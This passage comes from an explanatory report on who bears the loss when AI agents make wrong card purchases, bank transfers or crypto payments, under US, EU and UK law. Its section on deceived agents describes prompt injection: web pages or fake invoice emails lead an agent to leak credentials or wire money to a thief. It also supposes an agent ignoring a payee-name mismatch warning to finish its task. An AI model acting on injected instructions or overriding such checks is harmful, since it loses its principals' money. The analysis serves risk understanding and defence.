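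The same ground covers goods that differ from what the parties agreed, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. The test is whether the shop kept its agreement, not whether the agent followed the principal's instructions. If the agent ordered blue shoes and the shop sent black ones, the shop broke the agreement. But if the agent ordered blue shoes when the principal wanted black, the shop kept the agreement by sending blue, and it had no way of knowing what the principal had told the agent.

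In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the traveller's stated requirements but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could say that any sensible instruction to book a flight implies that the passenger must be able to catch it. That complaint is reasonable against the agent but weak against an airline that flies both legs on time.

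Regulation Z also covers goods that the consumer did not accept, so a principal who refuses the parcel has a stronger case than one who wears the shoes. State law determines what counts as acceptance. However, the CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, and blue shoes do comply if the agent ordered blue shoes. Refusing delivery may strengthen the principal's claim or help them get a voluntary refund, but it probably doesn't give them a general right to change their mind.

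Once the consumer has accepted the goods, a complaint about their quality is no longer a billing error. Regulation Z separately lets a cardholder raise against the issuer most of the claims that would be valid against the merchant. A cardholder might have such a claim if shoes that the shop described as waterproof leak. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. With some exceptions, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase took place. The claim covers only the part of the price that the cardholder still owes when first complaining, so someone who has paid the bill in full may have nothing left to withhold. Because the cardholder must have a valid claim against the merchant, these rules don't help if the agent simply chose badly.

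Other billing errors include bookkeeping mistakes, such as the issuer's arithmetic errors and credits it failed to post. An agent that orders ten pairs instead of one hasn't caused a billing error of this kind. But if the principal returns nine pairs and the shop's credit never reaches the account, that is a billing error. A cardholder can also dispute a charge to request clarification, including documents. This could help a principal who doesn't recognize something the agent bought, although it may lead only to an explanation and not a refund.

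These rights can depend on how the principal funds the agent. When a payment service stands between the card and the shop, the non-delivery rule generally still applies if the card is charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. It doesn't apply if the principal uses the card to load $200 into the agent's wallet and the agent spends the balance later. In that case the issuer lent money for a wallet balance, which the principal received even if the shoes never arrive. Mint describes an arrangement by the payments company Stripe under which the rule may still apply. Stripe gives the agent a one-time virtual card for the price of the purchase and charges the consumer's real card just afterwards.

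European payment law requires strong customer authentication for many card payments. Before the sale goes through, the cardholder must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Mekkaoui explains that once a customer has authenticated a payment, liability for fraud passes to the issuer, and the merchant rarely has to argue about whether the shopper was the cardholder. The remaining disputes mostly involve genuine customers. A European principal who personally approved the agent's checkout could hardly claim that a stranger made the purchase. But if the agent buys while its principal is asleep, nobody is there to authenticate the payment, and Mekkaoui asks how an issuer can verify a purchase that no human consciously made.

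### Registered agents and records of instructions

Visa and Mastercard have responded by trying to identify the agents and preserve evidence of what cardholders wanted. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets users place orders through agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

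Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework requires agents to register and pass verification before they transact. Mastercard is also adding Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of what the cardholder authorized and makes it available to consumers, merchants and banks. Both networks also supply agentic tokens, which replace the card number at checkout. According to Mint, a token can come with information on what the consumer wants to buy, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted.

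*When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, says that Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. A Regulation Z dispute can take half a year. If the 120 days run from the purchase, a company could delete the confirmation while the cardholder or merchant still needs it for the dispute.

TinyFish also points out that resolving a dispute over the wrong flight requires knowing what the agent ordered, what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose that flight over the others. Records of intent show what the user asked for but not necessarily the agent's reasoning, and a language model's later explanation of its own choice may not be accurate.

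Better records will not always help the cardholder. If the record shows an instruction to buy running shoes for up to $150 and the agent paid $140, the merchant has strong evidence that the purchase was authorized. If the limit was instead $100, the record proves that the agent disobeyed, but the cardholder may still be liable under the relatives' rule. The record would be more useful in a claim against the agent provider. It would help the cardholder against the issuer only if the law treated exceeding a recorded limit as unauthorized use or the issuer promised to pay anyway.

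### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express, which issues cards and runs its own network, has made such a promise. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents, together with a kit for developers. In American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the commitment is worded as something the company will do "in the future", with full terms to follow. The published conditions are as follows:

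- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and must use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express a statement of purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase must have departed from that statement.
- The cardholder must first have started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

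The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges the cardholder incurred as a direct result of the error. If an agent booked a hotel for the wrong night and the cardholder paid a fee to change it, the fee might qualify. American Express excludes fraudulent claims and may refuse claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can change the terms at any time.

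The statement of intent comes from a system called Intent Intelligence, for which American Express published a framework in October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes four stages:

1. The system records the customer's instructions and limits, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them.
2. It generates an identifier for the instructions and a token that serves as proof of them.
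3. The agent exchanges the token for a digital payment credential, which it uses in place of the card number.
4. During the rest of the purchase, the identifier and the token allow checks that the order matches what the customer approved.

ABC Money also reports that the system had no live integrations when the framework came out. The protection depends on receiving an authenticated statement of intent, so cardholders apparently could not yet rely on it.

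If the promise takes effect as described, it would close part of the gap that apparent authority leaves. A principal who asked for black running shoes in size 9 for under $100 and received a blue pair would have a claim, even though the shop did nothing wrong. But Wagner and Mushahwar's consumer, who asked for the best deal, might get nothing, because American Express uses "best" to illustrate an unverifiable instruction.

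This restriction makes sense for a company that has to check claims. Without it, a customer could wear the shoes for a week and then file a claim that they weren't nice. But the cover therefore works best for precise instructions, such as a size or a price, which a program can already check before payment. Purchases that only the principal can recognize as wrong, which spending rules already miss, are likely to fall outside the cover too. A principal can get more protection by giving more detailed instructions, but at some point it would be quicker to choose the shoes without an agent.

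### Who bears the loss, and false claims

If an issuer accepts "my agent chose the wrong shoes" as a valid dispute, the cost normally falls on a shop that fulfilled the order correctly. Goodwin adds that merchants with high chargeback rates may face penalties or lose their payment processor. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass this risk to the company operating the agent, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. American Express has not specified in its published terms whether it would pay for agent errors itself or recover the money from someone else.

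A chargeback involves the cardholder, the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant, so the company that could fix the agent may not hear of the dispute. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 that dispute processes leave out relevant parties and allocate liability unclearly. Even a successful chargeback may therefore not lead to the agent being retrained. The merchant has a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but it cannot retrain someone else's agent, so it can only block it. Mint reports that Amazon has blocked purchases by Meta's Muse assistant and that United Airlines plans to keep personal AI assistants from booking tickets, though the merchants' stated concerns also include losing data about their customers.

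Merchants also worry about customers who dispute purchases dishonestly, which the industry calls friendly fraud or first-party fraud. The customer keeps the goods and claims not to have authorized the payment. Goodwin expects some consumers who merely dislike an agent's choice to dispute it as a failure of delivery or acceptance, because Regulation Z covers those but not regret. Mekkaoui adds that issuers are inclined to give refunds because they want to please their cardholders.

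Nobody seems to know how common this is. Visa blames fraudulent disputes and administrative inefficiency for billions of dollars in avoidable costs, but it doesn't separate the two causes, and it makes the claim in an announcement of new dispute tools. Some executives told Mint that agents' purchases had a higher return rate than people's own purchases. However, a return is not a false claim, and the rate could also be higher because agents often buy the wrong thing.

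The consumer-protection objection to requiring stricter proof is that, although it would deter some liars, it would also cause honest cardholders to lose disputes because they have no access to the agent's logs. A cardholder who honestly doesn't recognize a purchase may look just like one who is lying, and the honest case should become more common with agents because the cardholder may never have seen the order. The merchant and the agent provider hold most of the evidence that would distinguish the two. Regulation Z partly accounts for this imbalance by barring issuers from automatically rejecting a claim just because the cardholder refuses to sign an affidavit or file a police report. An issuer may still end its investigation if it has no other way to learn the facts.

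The law also requires fewer refunds than the merchants' complaint implies. Regulation Z generally requires an issuer to credit the consumer's account only if the issuer finds that an error occurred or fails to follow the procedure, although Goodwin writes that the issuer must do so after a reasonable investigation. An issuer that properly investigated the case of the blue shoes could refuse the claim. If it gives a refund anyway to keep a good customer and charges the merchant, the merchant has reason to object, and shared records of intent should make the decision easier to contest. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS would instead put the loss on the AI providers whose software exceeded its instructions.

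## Which bank transfers can be recovered

A customer's right to recover a bank transfer depends on which payment rail carried it. That right may be stronger than a card chargeback, much weaker, or nonexistent, and a banking app may offer several rails through a single "pay" button.

A bank may owe its customer compensation even when the payment rail has no way to reverse a payment. Whether the principal can recover the money therefore depends on both the rail's rules and whether the agent's payment counts as authorized by law.

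### The rules on each rail

The automated clearing house, or ACH, is the US network that processes wages, bill payments and other routine payments in batches. It carries push payments, called credits, and pull payments, called debits. RTP and FedNow are the two US instant payment systems. SEPA, the single euro payments area, has direct debits and instant transfers. The United Kingdom's instant system is Faster Payments.

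| Rail | When it is final | Who can ask for the money back | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH debit | Settles within a day or two, but the payer's bank can still return it | The payer, through their own bank | No authorization | About 60 days for consumers, two banking days for most business debits |
| ACH credit | Settles within a day or two | The sender, through its bank | Duplicate, wrong amount, wrong recipient | Five banking days, with no guarantee of success |
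| US wire | When the payee's bank accepts it | The sender, but the payee's bank must normally agree | Unauthorized order, duplicate, wrong payee, excess amount | None fixed |
| RTP and FedNow | Within seconds | The sender's bank can send a request | Any, but the payee's bank may refuse | None fixed |
| SEPA direct debit (consumer scheme) | After the refund period | The payer, through their own bank | None needed at first, then lack of authorization | Eight weeks, then up to 13 months |
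| SEPA instant transfer | Within ten seconds | The payer's bank can send a recall | Duplicate, technical fault, fraud or payer's mistake | Ten business days for duplicates and technical faults, up to 13 months for the rest |
| UK Faster Payments | Usually within seconds | The payer, through their own bank | Wrong account details (best efforts only) or fraud | 13 months for fraud claims |

Direct debits in the SEPA consumer scheme are the easiest to recover. The payer can reclaim a debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, even for a bad purchase that the agent had full authority to make. If an agent signs its principal up for a €40 gym membership, the principal can get the latest payment back within days. However, the refund does not cancel the contract, so the gym can still demand the €40. The separate scheme for debits between businesses does not offer this refund.

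Recovering money through a recall is hard, even when the time limit is long. A payer has up to 13 months to complain that an instant SEPA transfer went to the wrong account, but the recipient generally has to agree to return the money, and a thief will have emptied the account long before the 13 months are up.

The amount at risk in a single instant payment has also grown. According to Goodwin's *Cards, Payments, And Consumer Banking* (2026), FedNow raised its limit per payment from $1 million to $10 million. Banks can set lower limits for their customers, but a company whose bank allowed the full amount could lose $10 million through one wrong instruction from its agent.

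### Cancelling a wire

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commerce, governs wires and commercial payment orders in the United States. All 50 states have adopted it in nearly the same form. New York's version (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025) lets the sender cancel an order until the bank accepts it, as long as the cancellation arrives early enough for the bank to act on it.

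If a company and its bank have agreed on a security procedure, a request to cancel a transfer must also pass that procedure, unless the bank waives it. When an agent handles the company's payments, the cancellation can fail because the employee who phones the bank may not have the credentials that the company gave to the agent.

After a bank accepts a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or the rules of the transfer system allow it. Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, cancellation also requires that the order was unauthorized or that the sender mistakenly sent a duplicate, paid someone who was not owed the money, or paid more than was owed. The payee's bank can then recover the money from the payee as far as the law on mistaken payments permits. The sender must cover the bank's losses and legal fees from the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

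These grounds cover some agent errors, such as paying an invoice twice, adding a zero to the amount or paying the wrong supplier. If an agent orders the wrong machine and wires the agreed price, the grounds don't apply, because the supplier was owed the money.

### Regulation E and the consumer's login

Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, covers debit cards, ACH payments and instant payments but generally not wires. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. This appears to protect consumers more than the credit card rule, under which apparent authority is enough to make the cardholder liable.

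But an exclusion removes most of the advantage. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device" (a card, a code or any other means of reaching the account). The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under an official comment, the consumer is fully liable for transfers by a relative who exceeds the permission given, just as with credit cards.

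Objecting that software isn't a person probably wouldn't help the consumer here either. If a company runs the agent, the bank can say that the consumer gave the login to that company, which counts as a person under Regulation E. If the consumer runs the agent personally, the bank can say that the consumer made the transfer.

Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay a plumber $180. On Monday it sends $1,800 as an instant payment, and the plumber refuses to return the difference. Her bank owes her nothing, because she supplied the login and the bank carried out the order. On Tuesday she phones the bank and withdraws the agent's permission. On Wednesday the agent, still logged in, sends $400 to a stranger. This transfer is unauthorized, and she should not be liable for any of it because she had already notified the bank. If the $400 had gone to her electricity bill, the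 bank could object that she had benefited.

Consumers are better protected against a thief than against an agent they gave their card to. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the loss to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft. After that the limit is $500, but a consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft can be liable without limit for later transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She reports the theft on Friday, after the two-day deadline, so she owes at most $500. If she had given the card to an agent that spent the same $700 against her instructions,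 she would owe all of it.

A company that has only an account number can also pull money out by ACH. Benton explains that if no access device was involved, the consumer isn't liable for unauthorized debits until 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first one. In his example, someone debits $200 in March, the bank sends the statement on 2 April, and another $400 leaves the account on 2 June. A consumer who complains on 3 June is liable only for the $400, and only if the bank shows that an earlier complaint would have prevented that debit. The rule protects consumers from a seller who keeps charging without permission, but it doesn't cover a subscription that the agent had the authority to accept.

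The bank must start investigating as soon as the consumer reports an error, even by phone, and must correct the error within one business day of finding it. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* adds that the bank cannot make the consumer contact the merchant first. Its list of errors includes an "incorrect" transfer, but if an agent types $1,800 by mistake, the bank has correctly followed a wrong instruction.

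### When someone deceives the agent

The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal tricks a consumer into revealing a login and then uses it to send the money, even if the consumer was careless. A consumer who is tricked into sending the money personally is in a weaker position, because nobody else initiated the transfer. La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025) reports that under Wells Fargo's online terms, a transfer isn't unauthorized merely because someone deceived or forced the customer into making it. Those terms can't override Regulation E, which protects a consumer who is forced to make a transfer at a cash machine.

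Prompt injection could lead to either result. If a malicious web page makes the agent reveal the bank password, and the attacker logs in and takes $2,000, the transfer looks like the CFPB's examples of stolen credentials. If the page makes the agent send the $2,000 itself, the bank can point out that the consumer gave the agent access. The argument that the attacker really initiated the transfer is weaker here than with credit cards, because Regulation E's comment on fraud concerns people who obtained the access device, and this attacker never had it. Both attacks take the same amount, and the consumer may have no way of knowing which is more likely.

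### What the banks' contracts can change

Giving an agent a bank login puts much more money at risk than the price of one purchase. Hunton explains that the agent then has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and that the bank can't tell its actions from the customer's. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October 2026 that they would not let outside agents log in and move money. They still let some customers share read-only account data with outside services, so an agent can report a low balance but not pay a bill.

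Other terms put the risk on customers. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that under Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November, customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. A consultant quoted there asks what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on. For consumers, Regulation E is fairly clear that the outcome depends on whether the bank has received notice, and that the customer doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's settings.

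Citi's new terms go further, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. They hold customers responsible for what third-party agents do, even after a hack, though not for what Citi's own AI tools do. These terms seem hard to reconcile with CFPB guidance, which says a transfer is unauthorized if a hacker makes it using account details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with. Federal law voids any agreement in which a consumer gives up the legal protections for unauthorized transfers. Citi could still rely on its terms when the agent itself made the transfer.

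Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour and sees the real uncertainty in disputes between users and agent providers. Regulators seem less sure. Hunton reports that they privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying. The law does look settled when an agent exceeds its instructions, at least by analogy with relatives and co-workers who do the same, but not when an agent is hacked or deceived.

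### A company's wire under Article 4A

Companies get less protection than consumers. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), a payment order binds a company if the company authorized it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. Even an unauthorized order can bind the company if it and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.

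Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The company and its bank have agreed that every payment order must carry a digital signature made with the company's secret key, which the agent has. The agent receives an email that seems to come from a steel supplier and gives a new account number. The agent uses that number and signs an $80,000 wire to a thief.

The bank would first argue that the order was authorized, since paying suppliers was the agent's job. If the company showed that the agent was allowed to pay only known accounts, the bank would rely on the security procedure instead. The signature was valid, so the company would be bound by the order unless the procedure was unreasonable or the bank acted in bad faith.

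The company can also avoid the loss under New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* if it proves that the order wasn't caused, even indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payments, anyone who got into its systems, or anyone who obtained the means of breaching the security procedure from a source it controlled. It must prove this even if it wasn't at fault. A company that stored the key with an agent would struggle to do so, whether the thief stole the key or persuaded the agent to use it. The bank might have to take the loss if the thief had broken into the bank's own systems instead.

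The company's only remaining option is the cancellation rule. The thief was not owed the $80,000, so the company has grounds to ask for it back, but the payee's bank must agree and the money must still be in the account.

The outcome would be different if the company had told its bank to reject wires to any account not on a list. If that instruction is on record and arrived in time, a bank that ignores it does not meet the conditions for enforcing an unauthorized order. Putting the same restriction in the agent's prompt does not bind the bank.

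A company might also argue that the security procedure was commercially unreasonable. A court considers, among other things, the size, type and frequency of the company's usual orders. A procedure adequate for five wires a month from a finance director may be inadequate for hundreds a day from an agent. But the company may lose this argument if the bank offered a reasonable procedure that included a confirming phone call and the company refused it so that the agent could work faster. The law deems the weaker procedure reasonable if the company also agreed on record to be bound by orders that passed it.

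### UK reimbursement for fraud

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities that pay by Faster Payments or by CHAPS, the UK's system for large transfers. The payer's bank reimburses the victim, normally within five business days, and collects half from the payee's bank. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment.

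The payer's bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund, unless the customer is vulnerable. With the full deduction, a victim who lost £10,000 would receive £9,900, and each bank would pay £4,950. Because the payee's bank pays half, it has a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts.

The rules exclude payments abroad, ordinary disputes with a genuine seller and customers who are themselves committing fraud. Banks can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the scheme's early months, banks returned more than four-fifths of the money lost in claims that met the conditions. They returned a smaller share of all scam losses, which include payments the scheme doesn't cover.

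It is unclear whether the scheme would cover a payment made by a deceived agent. The rules describe a criminal who deceives a consumer, but a principal whose agent pays a fake invoice overnight may never have seen it. The principal could argue that the agent was only a means of paying, and that a criminal used deception to take money meant for a real supplier. This reading fits the purpose of the scheme better, but a bank could fairly object that it makes banks insure software they didn't choose and can't inspect.

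The principal might instead claim that the payment was unauthorized, since UK law separately requires banks to refund payments the payer did not consent to. The bank would answer that the principal consented to whatever the agent ordered. The principal could therefore lose this claim because the agent had permission to pay, and also lose a fraud claim because no human was deceived.

The scheme doesn't cover an agent's mistakes when no fraud is involved. If an agent sends £1,800 to an honest plumber who was owed £180, there is no fraud to reimburse. If it mistypes the account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but doesn't have to refund what it can't recover.

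### New rules in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace the EU's main payment law. It still needs formal adoption, and then a transition period must pass before it applies. The regulation would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. This is narrower than the UK scheme, which also covers criminals who pose as shops or suppliers. The same question about a deceived agent arises under the EU rule.

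The UK Treasury has signalled that its modernised payment rules will address agent payments, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), notes of a June discussion among practitioners and academics. The participants also expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator.

Existing UK law may already cover payments made by AI agents. It regulates payment initiation services, which are companies that start a transfer from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. According to the roundtable notes, choosing a product is generally not a regulated activity, but initiating the payment is, so the company operating the agent would need a licence or a licensed partner. On this view, the existing liability rules would apply to payments authorized through an agent, and no separate regime would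 be needed.

This works best if the principal has set precise terms. In an example from the notes, a consumer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. A licensed service could compare the two numbers and refuse to pay. But participants worried that consumers would start instructing agents in open-ended conversation, making it much less clear what the consumers had agreed to. Payments by companies would be harder still, because several people may have to approve them and the company must decide how much of that power to delegate.

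### Checking the payee before the money leaves

A bank that can't reverse a payment can still check beforehand whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the receiving account. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. The payer sees the result before deciding whether to continue. UK banks call this check Confirmation of Payee. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check for free since October 2025.

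The United States has no equivalent duty covering all transfers. Article 4A generally lets the payee's bank rely on the account number alone, unless the bank knows that the name and number identify different people.

A name check would probably have saved the manufacturer's $80,000. The agent would have entered the steel supplier's name with the thief's account number, and the payee's bank would have reported that the name didn't match the account. But a mismatch normally produces only a warning. A person who sees it may phone the supplier, while an agent trying to finish its task might send the payment anyway, particularly if the thief had warned by email that the name would look different. The software that releases the payment should therefore stop it when there is a mismatch, whatever the agent concludes.

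A fraudster can pass the check by opening an account in the name of a fake shop and giving the agent that name. The check also doesn't catch a wrong amount, a duplicate payment or a bad choice of product. In the euro area, business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, and a company might well have its agent pay suppliers that way.

Banks also look for unusual payments, and UK banks can hold one for up to three extra business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Agents make these checks less reliable. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable said that banks have tuned their fraud detection to human habits, so it may flag an agent's legitimate payments just because a machine is making them. If a bank relaxes the checks to let agents' payments through, it may miss a prompt injection that misdirects thousands of agents at once.

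Goodwin recommends that agent providers pause and ask the user to confirm when a merchant is unusual, an amount is atypical or the agent is about to use a new payment rail. A new rail is easy to overlook because the payee and price can stay the same. But if an agent moves a €500 payment from a direct debit to an instant transfer, the user loses the right to reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason.

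## Why cryptocurrency transfers are final, and the exceptions

When an agent sends money to the wrong bank account, the principal can complain to two banks, and the law gives both some duties. Most cryptocurrency transfers involve no bank. The money moves between two addresses on a blockchain, and people can create an address without identifying themselves.

Anyone with an address's private key, a long secret number, can sign transfers from that address. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide to how Ethereum works, the network's software checks that the sender of each transfer has enough money and signed with the correct key. It accepts a transfer that passes these checks even if an agent misread the amount or a thief stole the key.

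Many computers keep copies of the ledger and independently check each new block (a batch of transfers). Deleting a payment from one copy would only make that copy differ from the rest. No company has a card network's power to force a chargeback on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

### How a transfer becomes hard to undo

A very recent transfer can still disappear, because two computers sometimes add different blocks at almost the same time and the network keeps only one of them. How long this risk lasts depends on the blockchain.

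On Bitcoin, the risk that a payment will be reversed shrinks with time but never reaches zero, which engineers call probabilistic finality. Nakamoto explains why in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency. To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power. Each block contains a fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who wants to change an old payment must therefore solve the puzzle again for its block and every later block, while the rest of the network keeps adding new ones. The network's computers accept whichever chain is longest.

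Nakamoto calculated the odds that a dishonest payer could reverse a payment by secretly building a rival chain in which the money goes back to him. If he has 10% of the network's computing power, he succeeds about 20% of the time when the recipient waits for one block after the one containing the payment, but only 0.09% of the time when the recipient waits for five. If he has 30%, the recipient has to wait for 24 blocks to bring the risk below 0.1%.

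Even this attacker can take back only money he recently spent himself, since he doesn't have anyone else's key. A principal whose agent has paid the wrong person also wants to take the money back, but starts later. By Nakamoto's formula, someone who is z blocks behind has a (q/p)^z chance of eventually catching up, where q is their share of the computing power and p is everyone else's. If the principal somehow controlled 10% of Bitcoin's computing power and noticed the mistake after an hour, about six blocks later, the chance of reversing the payment would be (1/9)^6, or about one in 530,000.

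Ethereum relies on deposits instead of puzzles. Validators, who check and vote on new blocks, deposit ETH that the network can destroy if they cheat. They vote on a checkpoint every 6.4 minutes, and a checkpoint becomes final after two successive rounds in which validators with at least two-thirds of the deposited ETH support it. Reversing it would cost attackers at least a third of all the deposited ETH. This is called economic finality, because reversal is possible but prohibitively expensive.

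Other blockchains have deterministic finality, which means that a transfer is either unconfirmed or final, with no period in which the odds of reversal gradually fall. One example is Arc, a blockchain from Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC. Its team says that a group of known institutions votes on each block, and the block is final once more than two-thirds of them commit to it (Arc, 2025). The institutions could not replace it later without breaking the protocol. The team was promoting its own product, and its speed figures come from internal tests.

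Recipients also differ in how cautious they are. The table shows how long Circle waits before crediting a deposit, alongside some longer estimates. The longer estimates for Bitcoin and Arc come from Arc, and the others come from an older Circle service for moving USDC between blockchains. Base is a blockchain that records its transactions on Ethereum.

| Blockchain | Circle's wait before crediting a deposit | Longer estimate |
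|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | About 40 minutes | About an hour |
| Ethereum | About 3 minutes | 13 to 19 minutes |
| Base | 3 to 9 minutes | 13 to 19 minutes |
| Solana | About 0.4 seconds | About 25 seconds |
| Arc | Under a second | About a second |

These waits protect the recipient, not the payer. Circle waits 40 minutes for Bitcoin payments, but if a principal notices a mistake after 20 minutes and the payment is already in a block, the principal cannot use the remaining 20 minutes to cancel it.

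### The case for final payments

Nakamoto made Bitcoin payments final on purpose. Banks and card companies can't offer a completely irreversible payment, because they can't avoid mediating disputes. Mediation raises the cost of every transaction and makes very small payments impractical. Sellers who fear a reversal also have to be wary of their customers and ask for more information than the sale requires, and they still accept some fraud as unavoidable. A payment that nobody can reverse would protect sellers from fraud and let them deal with strangers.

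The argument works well for what agents often buy. If an agent pays 50 cents for some data, the seller can't take the data back after the agent has read it, and contesting one dispute would cost far more than 50 cents. Nakamoto similarly argues that sellers of services that nobody can undo have no equally irreversible form of payment.

Final payments move the risk of fraud to the buyer, who may pay first and receive nothing. Nakamoto expected escrow to protect buyers and thought it would be easy to set up. Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper doesn't discuss honest payers who mistakenly send money to the wrong person or add a zero to the amount.

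### When someone intervenes

A final transfer stays on the record, but people have sometimes managed to freeze the money or return it.

A company that issues a stablecoin may control the program that runs it. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) quotes a statement that Paxos, which issues the stablecoin BUSD, can create and destroy the tokens at will and can freeze or remove the funds of people engaged in illicit activity. Particle.news' *Circle Weighs Off-Chain Refunds for USDC Transactions* reports that USDC, which Circle issues, can also be frozen, but that nobody can unwind a finalized transfer. Freezing stops the recipient from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the payer. The issuer must be willing to freeze them, and must do so before the recipient exchanges them for something that has no issuer, such as ETH. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but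 wants reversible transactions* criticises Circle for rarely freezing funds, even when they are stolen.

When a currency has no issuer, the people who run the network have to intervene to recover stolen money. The best-known case involved The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and took about 3.6 million ETH, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's own rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ETH to where investors could reclaim it, a change of rules known as a hard fork. Some users refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

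Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares that split with a more recent case. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, but was too slow to convert all of it. Sui's validators froze $162 million, or 73%. Cetus then asked for a vote on a software upgrade that would move the frozen money without the attacker's signature. Under the Sui Foundation's published rules, nothing would change if neither side had a majority by 3 June. According to the foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes and the vote ended early. Jakobson dates the result to 29 May, a week after the theft. Even then, the money went first to a wallet that requires several people's signatures, to be held until Cetus could carry out its plan for returning it.

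Circle treats a transfer on Sui as settled after about half a second, but this fast finality evidently doesn't prevent the validators from changing balances later. The upgrade left the theft on the record and added a transfer that the ordinary rules would have rejected. Arc's validators could presumably agree on a similar change, and they might find it easier than Bitcoin's scattered miners would because they are a small group of known institutions.

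In April 2026, somebody stole $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. Part of the money was on Arbitrum, a blockchain that depends on Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council can act in emergencies without a general vote. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that, in one operation, the council changed a contract on Ethereum, used the change to freeze 30,766 ETH and restored the original contract. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ETH at about $71.1 million, or 24% of the theft.

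The council acted within days. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had helped by supplying information about the thieves' identity. But the freeze couldn't affect money held outside Arbitrum. A blockchain investigator quoted by The Defiant said the thieves began moving funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin after the freeze. The victims didn't get the frozen ETH back immediately, because releasing it required a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

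A thief who wants ordinary money will often sell through an exchange. Because the exchange holds its customers' assets, it can refuse to release them if someone warns it in time. Wang and colleagues write that assets are seized this way only "in a few cases". Otherwise the payer depends on the recipient to return the money. The Bankr attacker returned about 80% of what he took, apparently after he was identified.

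### The $300 mistake

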